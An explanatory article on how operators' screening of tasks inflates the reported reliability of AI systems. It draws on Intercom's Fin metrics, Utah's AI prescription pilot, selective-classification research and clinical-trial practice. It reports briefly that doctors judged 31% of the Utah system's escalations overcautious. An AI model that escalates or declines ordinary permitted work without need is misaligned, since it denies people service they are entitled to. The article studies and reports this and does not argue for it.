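# How operators' screening of tasks inflates the reported reliability of deployed AI systems

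## What task filtering is and how it changes a success rate

Task filtering means keeping some cases away from an AI system, or out of its statistics, before calculating its success rate. A company may limit the requests its system accepts, pass awkward ones to staff, or drop certain cases from the count afterwards. The published success rate then covers only the remaining cases. It overstates how well the system would do on everything people bring to it if the excluded cases are harder than the rest, and understates it if they are easier. Research on the problem is spread across medicine, driving safety, statistics and machine learning.

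Intercom, a company that sells customer-service software, made such a change in the summer of 2026 to its reports on Fin, an AI agent that answers customers' questions. Sher's *Update to Fin performance metrics* explains the change with an imaginary client. In one month, Fin is active in 750 of the client's conversations and resolves 250. In another 250, it never gets the chance to answer because the client's rules hand the conversation to a member of staff. The old resolution rate was 250 out of 750, or 33%. The new rate leaves out the conversations Fin had no chance to answer, so the same 250 resolutions are now counted out of 500, which gives 50%.

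Sher's claim that the new figure is a truer reflection of Fin's performance has some merit. Some of the conversations that Intercom now excludes consist only of a customer typing "Hi", which doesn't test Fin. But others include real questions about topics reserved for staff, and neither percentage shows how Fin would have handled them.

### Terms

The operator is the organisation that deploys an AI system and controls what reaches it. With Fin, two organisations share this role, since the client writes the rules for handing over conversations and Intercom defines the statistic. A filter is any rule, gate or choice that keeps some cases away from the system or out of its statistics. Offered cases are those people bring, or would bring, for the system to handle. Served cases are the offered cases that pass the filter and are counted, and excluded cases are those it removes.

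Coverage is the share of offered cases that the system serves. The served rate, which operators usually report, is the success rate on served cases. The full rate is the success rate the system would have on all offered cases. Inflation is the served rate minus the full rate.

If all 1,000 conversations in Intercom's example count as offered cases, the new definition lowers coverage from 75% to 50% and raises the served rate from 33% to 50%. The full rate is unknown. It would be 25% if Fin would have failed in all 500 conversations it did not answer, and 75% if it would have succeeded in all of them. Intercom also publishes an "automation rate", resolved conversations divided by all conversations, which is 25% under both definitions. A client can use it to see how much work Fin takes off the staff, but it equals the full rate only if Fin would have failed in every conversation it did not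 answer.

Someone has to decide which cases count as offered, and the right choice is rarely obvious. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that a rate's denominator determines what it measures, and that the conditions of deployment are part of the claim. For a customer-service agent such as Fin, a "Hi" with no further message probably shouldn't count as an offered case. If the claim is about how well Fin handles what customers ask, a question about a disputed refund probably should count, even if the client never meant Fin to handle refunds.

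### Where filtering happens

Filtering can happen at any stage, from the design of a service to the writing of its annual report. Several of the examples below come from one pilot in Utah, where an AI system from the company Doctronic has been renewing prescriptions since January 2026.

- Operators fix a menu of permitted tasks. Doctronic limited its system to 191 commonly prescribed drugs and left out all injectables, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The menu can also change midway: slides in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* record the removal of one drug during the pilot.
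- They set eligibility rules for users. The Utah pilot takes only patients with chronic conditions who are already on stable treatment, as Medical Economics (2026) reported.
- Quality gates turn away poor inputs. In a Thai trial of software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs, the quality thresholds ruled out 8% to 39% of images, a range given in Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*.
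- Hard cases go to people. The Utah system passes a request to a doctor when it finds complications or a need for new laboratory tests.
- The system itself declines. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, had AI agents audit patient records and state their confidence in each verdict; a verdict below a set threshold went to a human reviewer. Machine-learning researchers use the name selective classification for letting a system decline such cases and scoring it on the rest.
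- Users choose what to bring. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compared its usage records with a fixed set of tasks from the evaluation group METR. On METR's tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time when the work would take a person about 2 hours. In conversations on Anthropic's own website the halfway point was about 19 hours. One reason the company gives is that people bring tasks they expect to work, though they also break long tasks into steps and correct the model as it goes.
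- Operators remove cases after the event. Intercom recalculated Fin's rates back to 1 October 2025, so conversations that counted when they took place have since left the denominator.

The filters compound, so three in a row that each let through 90% of the tasks that reach them leave a coverage of 73%. An operator's records often show only the last filter, because a patient who sees that a drug is not on the list may never send a request.

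### The inflation identity

The relation between the served rate and the full rate is simple bookkeeping. The system's successes on all offered cases are its successes on served cases plus the successes it would have had on excluded cases. Dividing each of these by the number of offered cases gives

full rate = coverage × served rate + (1 − coverage) × success rate on excluded cases.

Subtracting both sides from the served rate and collecting terms gives

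inflation = (1 − coverage) × (served rate − success rate on excluded cases).

Inflation is therefore the share of tasks the filter removes multiplied by how much worse the system would do on those tasks than on the rest. A filter that removes very few tasks cannot inflate the success rate much, however hard those tasks are, and neither can one that removes half of all tasks if the removed tasks are typical.

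Suppose an operator's users make 10,000 requests. The system serves 8,000 of them and succeeds on 7,600, a served rate of 95%. It would have succeeded on 1,100 of the 2,000 excluded requests, or 55%. The full rate is then 8,700 out of 10,000, or 87%. The inflation is 8 percentage points, which is the excluded share of requests (20%) times the 40-point gap between the success rates on served and excluded requests.

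The success rate on excluded cases has to be the AI system's own. Chatrath and colleagues use an equation of the same form, but its second term is the human reviewers' success rate, so their result measures the AI and its reviewers together. In their tests, GPT-5.4 alone was right in 72.8% of cases. It qualified for a 76% target once people reviewed 39.2% of its verdicts, assuming reviewers succeed nine times in ten. The 76% figure is therefore appropriate only for a hospital that will employ the reviewers.

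### Why the failure rate matters more

A fall from 95% to 87% looks modest. The same change takes the failure rate from 5% to 13%, a factor of 2.6. Readers concerned with safety should look at this second pair of numbers, since harm comes from failures, and a plan for supervision or compensation that allows for 5 failures in every 100 requests will not cope with 13. The factor follows from the identity:

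full failure rate ÷ served failure rate = coverage + (1 − coverage) × (failure rate on excluded cases ÷ failure rate on served cases).

In the example, the system fails nine times as often on excluded cases as on served ones (45% against 5%), so the factor is 0.8 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6. The effect grows as systems get better. If the served success rate is 99.9%, coverage is still 80%, and the system would succeed on 95% of excluded cases, filtering inflates the success rate by just under one percentage point. Most readers would ignore that difference, but the failure rate across all cases is almost eleven times the rate on served cases.

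Filtering can also leave the success rate unchanged or lower it. The figures below all assume 8,000 served requests with a 95% success rate, and vary only how many of the other 2,000 requests would have succeeded.

| Excluded requests that would succeed | Full rate | Inflation (points) | Full failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 76% | 19 | 24% |
| 1,100 (55%) | 87% | 8 | 13% |
| 1,900 (95%) | 95% | 0 | 5% |
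| 1,960 (98%) | 95.6% | −0.6 | 4.4% |
| 2,000 (100%) | 96% | −1 | 4% |

Inflation is zero when the excluded cases are as hard as the served ones. A usage limit might have this effect. If Fin stops answering once a client has used up its monthly allowance, the questions that arrive late in the month may be no harder than the earlier ones. Inflation is negative when the filter removes easy cases, as it would if a client used a scripted workflow to answer "Where is my order?" and left the complaints to the AI. With a served rate of 95% and coverage of 80%, filtering can raise the success rate by up to 19 points but lower it by at most one.

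In the first five months of the Utah pilot, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. It sent the other 28% to a doctor, and the doctors judged 31% of these escalations overcautious. Suppose the system had instead renewed every prescription, and that of the escalated cases, only the 31% judged overcautious should have been renewed. Its success rate across all cases would then have been about 74%, which is a failure rate of 26%, compared with 9% for the cases where it recommended renewal.

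That estimate is rough and probably too harsh, since a doctor may agree with an escalation because a test result is missing, even if the renewal would have turned out fine. The sample was also small, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the reviewing doctors were Doctronic's own. Still, the gap is no reason to fault the filter, which is meant to hand over requests that the system might get wrong. The extra failures would occur only if the operator accepted more kinds of tasks, if cases slipped past the filter, or if someone else installed the same system without the same screening. Doctronic hopes to add drugs to its list, and according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), it expects to move soon from having doctors review every renewal to fully automating renewals.

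### Disclosed and undisclosed filtering

If the scoring is sound, a served rate is accurate for the served cases, even after filtering. The wrong conclusions people may draw from it depend on how much they know about the filter.

An operator that discloses its filtering publishes the rule and the number of cases the rule removes. The contract for the Utah pilot goes further. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly counts of the requests the AI accepts and denies, with the rate at which doctors agree in each group. Readers who know the rule and the coverage are unlikely to mistake the served rate for the full rate. They can still misjudge claims about cases outside the served group, such as how the system would do with a longer list of drugs or less stable patients, because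 coverage only limits how large the inflation can be. In the 10,000-request example, someone who knows the 95% served rate and the 80% coverage, but nothing about the excluded requests, can place the full rate anywhere from 76% to 96%.

When operators don't disclose filtering, readers take the served rate for the full rate, and so misjudge comparisons and trends. Suppose two operators run the same system on the same 10,000 requests, and one serves everything while the other excludes the 2,000. The first will report 87% and the second 95%, and a buyer will think the second has better software. An Intercom client who saw Fin's resolution rate climb from 33% to 50% in July, without knowing that the definition had changed, would conclude that Fin had improved. Intercom did announce the change, and let clients switch back to the old figures on its standard dashboards until 3 August 2026. Custom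 reports that clients had already built still use the old definition, so two managers at one company could open different reports and find 33% and 50% for the same month.

Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of filtering was used. Lin and colleagues point out that the operator usually holds the most complete records, and may also define the categories of events and choose the baseline for comparison. They want the definitions and analysis made public, but they do not dismiss operators' own figures, since in many cases nobody else could produce any.

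People who rely on a success rate that covers only the cases a system served can handle the excluded cases in four ways. They can judge the system only on the work it accepts, reasoning that knowing what to turn away is part of doing a job well. They can count every case presented, so that a request the system never handled counts against it as unresolved. They can correct the rate statistically by giving more weight to served cases that resemble the excluded ones, which works only if some cases of every kind got through the filter. Or they can run the system on a random sample of the excluded cases and score the results.

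## The case for judging a system only on the work it accepts

Many machines are safe partly because people refuse to use them for unsuitable work. A lift has a maximum load, and an airliner has a limit on the crosswind in which pilots may land it. Nobody marks down a lift's safety record for the overloaded trips it would have failed to complete. People who judge an AI system only on the work it accepts want to treat it the same way.

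The argument for judging a system only on the work it accepts is strongest for someone whose request the system will accept. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, the system succeeds on 95% of the 8,000 it serves and would succeed on 87% of all 10,000. A person whose request has passed the filter, and who knows nothing else about it, should expect a 95% chance of success. The 87% figure would apply only if the operator served every request, which it doesn't. Scoring operators on refused requests could also do harm, because it would give them a reason to accept requests they should turn away.

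Safety engineers also treat the ability to decline as part of a good design. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow the principle that "systems should know what they do not know" from aviation and nuclear power. They add that a less capable system can be highly reliable within the range of conditions it is fit for.

### The operational design domain

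Makers of automated vehicles have a formal version of this idea, called the operational design domain. It is the stated conditions in which a vehicle's automation should work, such as the type of road, the weather and the time of day. A system might be designed for motorways in dry daylight, for example. It should not engage outside those conditions, and if they stop holding during a drive, it should hand over to a person or stop safely. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, accepts trips only within a set service area.

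A domain of this kind is a good basis for a success rate because the operator writes it down before the trips and so cannot change it afterwards to exclude failures. Outsiders can also check most of the conditions, such as whether it was raining, but they usually can't check how confident a piece of software was.

Conditions can change during a trip, though. Suppose a car sets off in clear weather, fog comes down, and the car crashes. The operator should count this trip rather than drop it on the ground that the car was outside its domain when it crashed. A passenger getting into a car in clear weather wants to know how trips that start in clear weather turn out, including the ones that run into fog.

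### Explanatory and pragmatic trials

Medical statisticians faced the same problem with patients who drop out of trials. Much of their thinking goes back to a 1967 paper by two French statisticians, Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch. The James Lind Library's *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* sets out their argument that most trials were badly formulated because they mixed up two purposes. An explanatory trial tests whether a treatment works in the way researchers think it does, under set conditions. A pragmatic trial helps doctors choose between treatments in ordinary use. *Making trials matter* reduces the contrast to two questions: "can the intervention work?" and "does the intervention work when used in normal practice?"

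"Explanatory and Pragmatic Attitudes in Therapeutical Trials" gives the example of a trial comparing radiotherapy alone with radiotherapy after 30 days of a drug that sensitises the tumour. In an explanatory trial, patients getting radiotherapy alone should also wait 30 days, so that the drug is the only difference between the groups. In a pragmatic trial they should start at once, since no doctor would make them wait without a reason.

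Explanatory and pragmatic trials also differ in whom they admit and whom they count. Explanatory trials select patients strictly, and sometimes leave out people who don't take their medicine reliably. They sometimes choose sicker patients over easier cases, because sicker patients have more room to improve. On the explanatory view, patients who withdraw were unsuitable from the start and should be left out of the analysis. The pragmatic view is that they should stay in, because withdrawals are part of what happens when doctors use the treatment.

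Clinical trials have since moved towards counting every patient. In the Anturane Reinfarction Trial, which tested a drug in people who had survived a heart attack, the investigators left some patients out of the results they submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration. The result was no longer statistically significant in a reanalysis that included those patients. Regulators now expect an analysis of every patient allocated to a treatment, even in explanatory trials, though investigators may still be as selective as they like before the trial starts. The same rule would be sensible for AI operators. They could choose which tasks to accept, but would have to count every task they accepted, including the trip that ran into fog.

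A served rate can be a pragmatic result even though, like an explanatory one, it comes from selected cases. Schwartz and Lellouch defined the pragmatic approach by whether the patients in the trial belong to the class to which people will apply its conclusions. By that test, a served rate is pragmatic for the next request that passes the same filter, but for requests that the filter would have stopped, it is at best evidence that the system can work.

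### Selective classification

Machine-learning researchers have formalized the idea of declining unsuitable work. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) used the name "selective classification" for what earlier writers had called classification with a reject option, and described a trade-off between risk and coverage. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the method to modern neural networks.

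A selective classifier has two parts. The predictor f takes a case x and gives an answer f(x). The acceptance rule g looks at the same case and gives 1 if the system should answer and 0 if it should decline. Write y for the correct answer, and let the loss be 1 when f(x) is wrong and 0 when it is right. With E standing for the average over all offered cases,

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[loss × g(x)] ÷ E[g(x)].

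The numerator of the second fraction is the share of all offered cases that the system accepted and failed. In the running example, that is 400 out of 10,000, or 4%. Dividing by the coverage of 80% gives a selective risk of 5%, so selective risk is the same as the failure rate on served cases.

In most systems, g compares a confidence score with a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets in more cases and usually more failures. The risk–coverage curve plots the selective risk at every level of coverage. The table below gives an invented curve for the 10,000 requests, starting with those that have the highest confidence scores.

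| Coverage | Served requests | Failures among them | Failure rate on served requests | Failure rate on the requests added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4,000 | 60 | 1.5% | – |
| 60% | 6,000 | 150 | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| 80% | 8,000 | 400 | 5% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 720 | 8% | 32% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1,300 | 13% | 58% |

A perfect confidence score would rank all 1,300 failures last, so the system could serve 87% of requests without a failure. If the score were unrelated to whether the system fails, the failure rate would stay at about 13% no matter how many requests the system declined.

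The last column matters to anyone whose request is only just accepted. At 80% coverage the operator can truthfully report a 5% failure rate, yet the 2,000 accepted requests with the lowest confidence fail 12.5% of the time. The 95% success rate is therefore right for a person who knows only that the system accepted the request, but too high for one who also knows that the request was unusual. The operator should also use this column to choose a threshold. If a failure does ten times as much harm as a referral to staff, the operator should stop accepting requests once their chance of failure passes 10%, which on this curve probably happens between 60% and 80% coverage.

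### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Harms are often hard to quantify. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of the harm done when an autopilot disengages. They start instead from a failure rate the user will tolerate and look for the threshold that meets it with the highest coverage. Their procedure needs a sample of cases with known answers.

1. Sort the sample by the system's confidence and put a trial threshold in the middle.
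2. Count the errors among the cases above the threshold.
3. Work out the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors.
4. If this bound is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise raise it. Repeat, halving the range of possible thresholds each time.

The third step uses the binomial distribution. If the true error rate is b, the chance of seeing no errors in 1,000 accepted cases is (1 − b) to the power of 1,000. That chance falls to one in a thousand when b is 0.69%, so a user who sees no errors can be 99.9% sure that the true rate is no higher. But the procedure tries several thresholds, and each try is another chance to be misled by luck. With 5,000 cases it makes 13 tries, and dividing the one-in-a-thousand risk among them raises the upper bound on the error rate to 0.94%.

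Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Their network was wrong on about 6.5% of images when it answered on all of them. With a target error rate of 1%, it answered on 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. By the inflation identity, it would have been wrong on roughly 27% of the images it declined. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, they could guarantee an error rate of 2% while answering on almost 60% of images, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's top five guesses.

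The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same source as the sample. It also applies only to accepted cases on average, and may not hold for a particular kind of case.

### Selective answering in language models

Recent work applies the same approach to language models, which can decline a question instead of inventing an answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that measures the error rate among accepted answers on a calibration set, computes an upper confidence bound on it, and picks the most permissive threshold that meets the target. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) covers long texts, where a model can make a doubtful claim vaguer instead of withholding the whole answer. Its calibration sets held 30% of the prompts in each benchmark, and over 500 runs per dataset the error rate on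 the remaining prompts stayed close to the target.

A system with a poor confidence score can meet this kind of guarantee, but only by declining nearly everything. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested Qwen-7B, a small open model, on a set of science questions called ARC-Challenge. When the confidence score was based on the average likelihood the model gave to the words of its answer, the model could answer fewer than 1% of the questions while keeping its error rate at 10%. When the score came from the model checking its own answers, it could answer 46%. Checking helped much less on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. With the model answering 80% of the questions, checking cut the error rate from 44% to 40%, while a simpler score based on summed likelihoods cut it to 37.5%.

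A fair comparison of two systems also requires equal coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) makes this point about models trained to abstain. Such a model has one fixed level of coverage, so it should be compared with a rival whose threshold gives the same coverage.

### Whether agents can foresee their own failures

This argument depends on a filter that can tell hard cases from easy ones. The best evidence on whether AI agents can do this filtering themselves comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project. Rabanser and colleagues used HAL to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, running each task five times. The first, GAIA, has 165 research tasks that require web browsing and work with files. The second, τ-bench, simulates customer service, and they used 26 airline tasks from it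 that another team had checked for errors. After each run, they asked the agent to rate its confidence in its result from 0 to 100.

They then measured calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate, and discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successes from failures. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so no threshold on its confidence could improve the served rate.

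Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models are worse than older ones. Discrimination is measured as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, so random scores would give 0.5. The invented curve in the table above gives about 0.86. All 15 agents scored lower than that on GAIA, where the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page lists values from 0.57 to 0.80.

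More accurate agents aren't necessarily better at screening out the tasks they would fail. The most accurate agent has the lowest discrimination. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 79.2% of GAIA tasks with a discrimination of 0.57. If its confidence scores for successes and for failures followed bell curves of the same width, declining the fifth of tasks on which it was least confident would cut its failure rate only from about 21% to about 19%. One of the two agents that reached a discrimination of 0.80 solved just a third of the tasks.

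On τ-bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a discrimination score of 0.52, barely better than chance. GPT-5.5 had almost the same success rate, about 80%, but the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives its discrimination as 0.72. Rabanser and colleagues also drew accuracy–coverage curves, which are inverted risk–coverage curves. On GAIA, most models became modestly more accurate by declining tasks, and a few gained a lot. On τ-bench, most curves looked no different from random ones, with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 as modest exceptions. These estimates are rough because they rest on 26 tasks, and the newest model in the study dates from May 2026.

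The test probably favors agents in one way, because they gave their confidence after finishing the task, when they could see the full record. A filter that screens requests on arrival has less information. In customer service, waiting until the end may also be too late, because the agent may already have cancelled the booking or issued the refund.

The test is harsh in another way, because it covers only what agents report about themselves and operators have other filters. They can train a separate model on past cases to predict failures, or use a fixed rule such as the list of permitted drugs in the Utah prescription pilot. The HAL results are a good reason to distrust a served rate that depends on an agent's stated confidence, but they have little bearing on a filter that works by drug or type of request.

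Reliability matters more when nobody reviews a system's output. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* page accepts moderate reliability for coding assistants, whose work people review. For agents that act alone, it calls a 90% success rate unacceptable if nobody can predict the failures.

### Unequal gains across groups

A filter can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy for some groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary classifiers on five datasets and gradually raised the confidence threshold. Average accuracy rose on all five. Accuracy for the group that started out worst rose slowly on one dataset, went up and down on three, and fell on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, because the model's more confident predictions for that group were more likely to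 be wrong.

Filtering can widen the gap between groups even when it raises accuracy in the worst one. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, cutting the share of examples the model answered from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. The worst group's failure rate was one and a half times the other's before filtering and five times afterwards.

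The cause is usually a misleading shortcut. In one dataset, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube. It may then be confidently wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube, whose condition doctors may not have noticed yet. A confidence threshold will not send such a patient to a doctor, because the model's confidence is high.

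Jones and colleagues also compared each filter with an imaginary one that kept the same numbers of right and wrong answers but picked them without regard to group. The real filters did substantially worse for the group with the lowest accuracy. Their mathematical analysis suggests this is because declining cases tends to widen any accuracy gap that exists when the model answers everything. When they trained models to be about equally accurate across groups at full coverage, filtering helped every group. However, developers often don't know each person's group during training, which this remedy requires.

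Later research has looked for guarantees that hold within groups. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) applies this to selective answering. Such guarantees are hard to establish for small groups, which supply little data. If a group has 100 accepted cases in the sample and the system gets all of them right, the upper bound on its error rate for that group, at 99.9% confidence, is still 6.7%. An operator that promises a failure rate of at most 5% for every group would have to collect more cases from that group or stop serving it.

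### When the served rate is an honest figure

The argument for judging a system on accepted work holds only for some served rates. The operator must state the domain in advance, in terms an outsider could apply to a new case, and must count every case that begins inside it, however the case ends. "Routine requests" is too vague, because an operator can decide afterwards that any request that went wrong wasn't routine.

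Operators should report coverage beside the success rate, and the coverage figure should include the effect of every filter between the cases offered and the cases served. If a filter depends on confidence, operators should also report coverage and success rates for the main groups of users, because the average can improve while one group does worse.

The published rate applies only if the filter in use is the one it was measured with. A clinic that installs the same software with a looser threshold, or an operator that adds drugs to its list, needs a new measurement. An operator that keeps its filter but replaces the model also needs one, because a threshold set for one model's confidence scores may be badly wrong for another's.

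Finally, someone has to handle the excluded cases safely. In the Utah pilot, they go to a doctor. Patients whose eye photographs fail a quality check need another examination. Geifman and El-Yaniv imagine a self-driving car that recognises a situation it can't handle and alerts the human driver, "hopefully not sleeping at that time". The people who take over also need enough time for the work. At 80% coverage, 2,000 of every 10,000 requests go to staff, and in the running example the system would get these wrong 45% of the time. If nobody handles them, the 95% figure is still accurate for the other 8,000, but it doesn't measure how well the service treats everyone who comes to it.

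## The case for counting every case presented

People who want to count every case presented would divide by all 10,000 requests in the running example. The system resolved 7,600 of them, so they would report 76% and list the other 2,400 as unresolved, whether the system got them wrong or never saw them. The idea comes from medical trials, where statisticians have long worried about how results change when patients are missing from them.

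Investigators can exclude patients from a trial's results at three points. They turn some away under the eligibility rules, drop others during a run-in (a period of treatment before the main trial), and leave some out of the analysis after the trial has begun. AI operators do something similar at each point.

### Strict eligibility rules

In a randomised trial, investigators assign patients to treatments by chance. Turning people away before assignment doesn't favour either treatment, so the comparison is still fair for the patients who take part. But they may not resemble the patients doctors will later treat. *Making trials matter* points out that a trial can be unbiased and still be irrelevant beyond its own setting and patients.

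Clinical trials can exclude a very large share of patients. *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials* (Rothwell, 2006) cites a review of 214 drug trials in heart attack patients. More than 60% of the trials excluded people over 75, although over half of heart attacks happen in that age group. One hospital taking part in a stroke trial screened 192 patients over two years to find one who was eligible. Strict selection is avoidable, though. GISSI-1, a trial of clot-dissolving treatment, recruited 90% of the heart attack patients who arrived within 12 hours with a definite diagnosis and no medical reason against treatment.

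Rothwell chose his examples to make a point, so they don't show what is typical. *Exclusion rates in randomized controlled trials of treatments for physical conditions* (He, Morales and Guthrie, 2020) reviewed 50 studies that had applied trials' entry rules to ordinary patients with the same condition. The studies covered 305 trials and 31 conditions. The median trial would have excluded 77.1% of patients. The median was 96% for asthma trials, 83% for high blood pressure and 35% for atrial fibrillation, a disorder of heart rhythm.

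These figures could be too high or too low. Most of the studies applied only some of a trial's eligibility rules, which makes the exclusion rate too low, but some compared a trial with patients for whom the treatment was never intended, which probably makes it too high. The average exclusion rate was about 60% in the comparisons that He and colleagues judged to be at low risk of bias, and 17 percentage points higher in the rest.

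A high exclusion rate doesn't show which way a result is biased. According to Rothwell, patients in trials usually do better than those outside, often much better, because they had a better outlook to begin with. Investigators can also select the people giving the treatment. In a trial of surgery on narrowed neck arteries, they initially rejected 40% of the surgeons who applied. Deaths from the operation were eight times as common in reports that other surgeons published over the next five years as in the trial. But He and colleagues found that the most common entry rule concerned the severity of the disease and usually selected sicker patients.

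An operator that limits its AI system to a list of permitted tasks is in much the same position as a clinical trial that excludes some patients. Suppose the list excludes as large a share of requests as the median trial does of patients, and the system succeeds on 95% of the rest. Its success rate across all requests could then be anywhere from 22% to 99%, depending on how it would do on the excluded ones.

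Readers often can't see the eligibility rules either. Rothwell cites a review of trials that had prompted the US National Institutes of Health to send alerts to doctors. The trials had 31 eligibility criteria on average, of which 63% appeared in the main trial report and only 19% in the alert.

### Run-in periods

In a run-in, investigators give eligible patients a placebo or the real drug for a few weeks, then exclude some of them before randomising the rest. Placebo run-ins exclude people who don't take their pills. Run-ins with the real drug exclude people who have side effects or don't improve, and Rothwell considers these more likely to make the results unrepresentative.

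The PARADIGM-HF trial compared sacubitril/valsartan, then a new treatment for heart failure, with an older drug, enalapril. *Factors associated with noncompletion during the run-in period before randomization* (Desai, Solomon and colleagues, 2016) describes the trial's two run-in phases, which used the real drugs.

1. Patients took enalapril twice a day for two weeks.
2. Those who tolerated it took sacubitril/valsartan for four to six weeks.
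3. Those who tolerated both drugs entered the trial proper, where chance decided which of the two they would take.

At each step, patients also needed satisfactory kidney function and potassium levels, according to *"Real World" Eligibility for Sacubitril/Valsartan in Unselected Heart Failure Patients*. Before randomisation, they had to have a systolic blood pressure of at least 95 and no symptoms of low blood pressure.

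Of the 10,521 patients who entered the run-in, 8,442 were randomised and 2,079, about one in five, dropped out. *Neprilysin Inhibitors in Heart Failure* reports dropout rates of 10.4% in the enalapril phase and 10.3% in the second phase. Patients with more severe heart failure, lower blood pressure or poorer kidney function were more likely to drop out.

After randomisation, 14.0% of patients on sacubitril/valsartan had symptoms of low blood pressure, compared with 9.2% on enalapril. All of these patients had already taken both drugs for weeks without having to stop, so the rate is probably higher than 14.0% among patients starting sacubitril/valsartan for the first time. But according to ReachMD's *Literature*, a summary of the work by Desai and colleagues, the run-in exclusions did not affect the size of the drug's benefit over enalapril on any of the key outcomes.

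Some investigators go further and select patients for whom the drug has already worked. In a trial of tacrine, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, 632 patients entered a six-week first phase, and only the 215 who improved on tacrine went on to the main comparison with placebo. A run-in can also hide serious harm. In two trials of the heart drug carvedilol, investigators excluded 6% and 9% of eligible patients during the run-in, mainly because of worsening heart failure and other adverse events, some of them fatal. Complications were much rarer in the randomised phase.

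An operator does the equivalent of a run-in if it tries its system on twenty kinds of request, withdraws the five it handles worst, and only then starts counting cases. Withdrawing them may be the right decision, but a reader who sees only the later figure will not learn that a quarter of the planned kinds of request failed in the trial.

### Removal after randomisation

Some patients stop taking their treatment, break the trial's rules or stop coming to appointments. Investigators who leave them out of the analysis can find a difference between two treatments where none exists.

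Suppose a drug has no effect on survival. Investigators give it to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100. Each group has 20 frail patients, of whom 10 will die, and 80 stronger ones, of whom 8 will die. The drug makes the frail patients feel sick, and all 20 stop taking it. If the investigators leave those 20 out, the death rate is 8 out of 80 on the drug (10%) and 18 out of 100 on the placebo (18%). The drug then appears to cut deaths by almost half. If they count everyone, the rate is 18% in both groups.

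In an intention-to-treat analysis, investigators count all patients in their randomly assigned groups, whatever treatment the patients went on to take. The usual alternative, per-protocol analysis, covers only those who followed the plan. *Addressing Dichotomous Data for Participants Excluded from Trial Analysis* recommends intention-to-treat because it preserves the balance that randomisation created between the groups.

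Nüesch, Trelle and colleagues (2009), in *The effects of excluding patients from the analysis in randomised controlled trials*, measured how much such exclusions matter in practice. They examined 14 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many trials) of treatments for arthritis pain in the hip or knee, covering 167 trials in total. The investigators had analysed every patient in 39 of the trials. In the other 128, they had left some out or the report didn't make clear whether they had. The median exclusion was 7.2% of patients and the largest was 40%.

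On average, treatments looked better by 0.13 standard deviations of pain score in the trials with exclusions. That is between a quarter and a half of the typical benefit of an arthritis treatment. However, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.29 better to 0.04 worse, so the average difference could be due to chance. The results also varied a lot between meta-analyses. Of the five with a statistically significant difference, the treatment looked better in trials with exclusions in four and worse in one.

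When Nüesch and colleagues kept only the trials that had analysed every participant, the estimated benefit fell in ten meta-analyses and rose in four. Six of the estimates were no longer statistically significant, partly because the median number of trials per meta-analysis fell from 11 to 2. The trials with exclusions were also older and less often reported a sound method of concealing which treatment came next, though adjusting for this barely changed the average.

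Cancer researchers have tested the effect more directly by adding excluded patients back into the analysis. *Individual Participant Data (IPD) Meta-analyses of Randomised Controlled Trials* describes a project covering 133 cancer trials. The original investigators had left patients out of 69% of them. Adding back about 1,800 patients made the new treatments look worse, usually by a small amount. In soft tissue sarcoma, chemotherapy's estimated reduction in the death rate shrank from 15% to 10%.

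Removing cases late is just as risky for an AI success rate, because by then the operator can see how each case ended. Under intention-to-treat, however, investigators record whether a patient who stops taking a drug lives or dies, rather than scoring every dropout as a failure. If they don't know the outcome, they have to estimate it. Nüesch and colleagues recommend filling each gap with several simulated values, so that the analysis reflects the uncertainty.

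The closest equivalent for an AI service would be to follow every request to its end, including those that went to staff, and count how many people got what they needed. This count would measure the whole service, including its staff, rather than the AI system alone.

### Intention to diagnose

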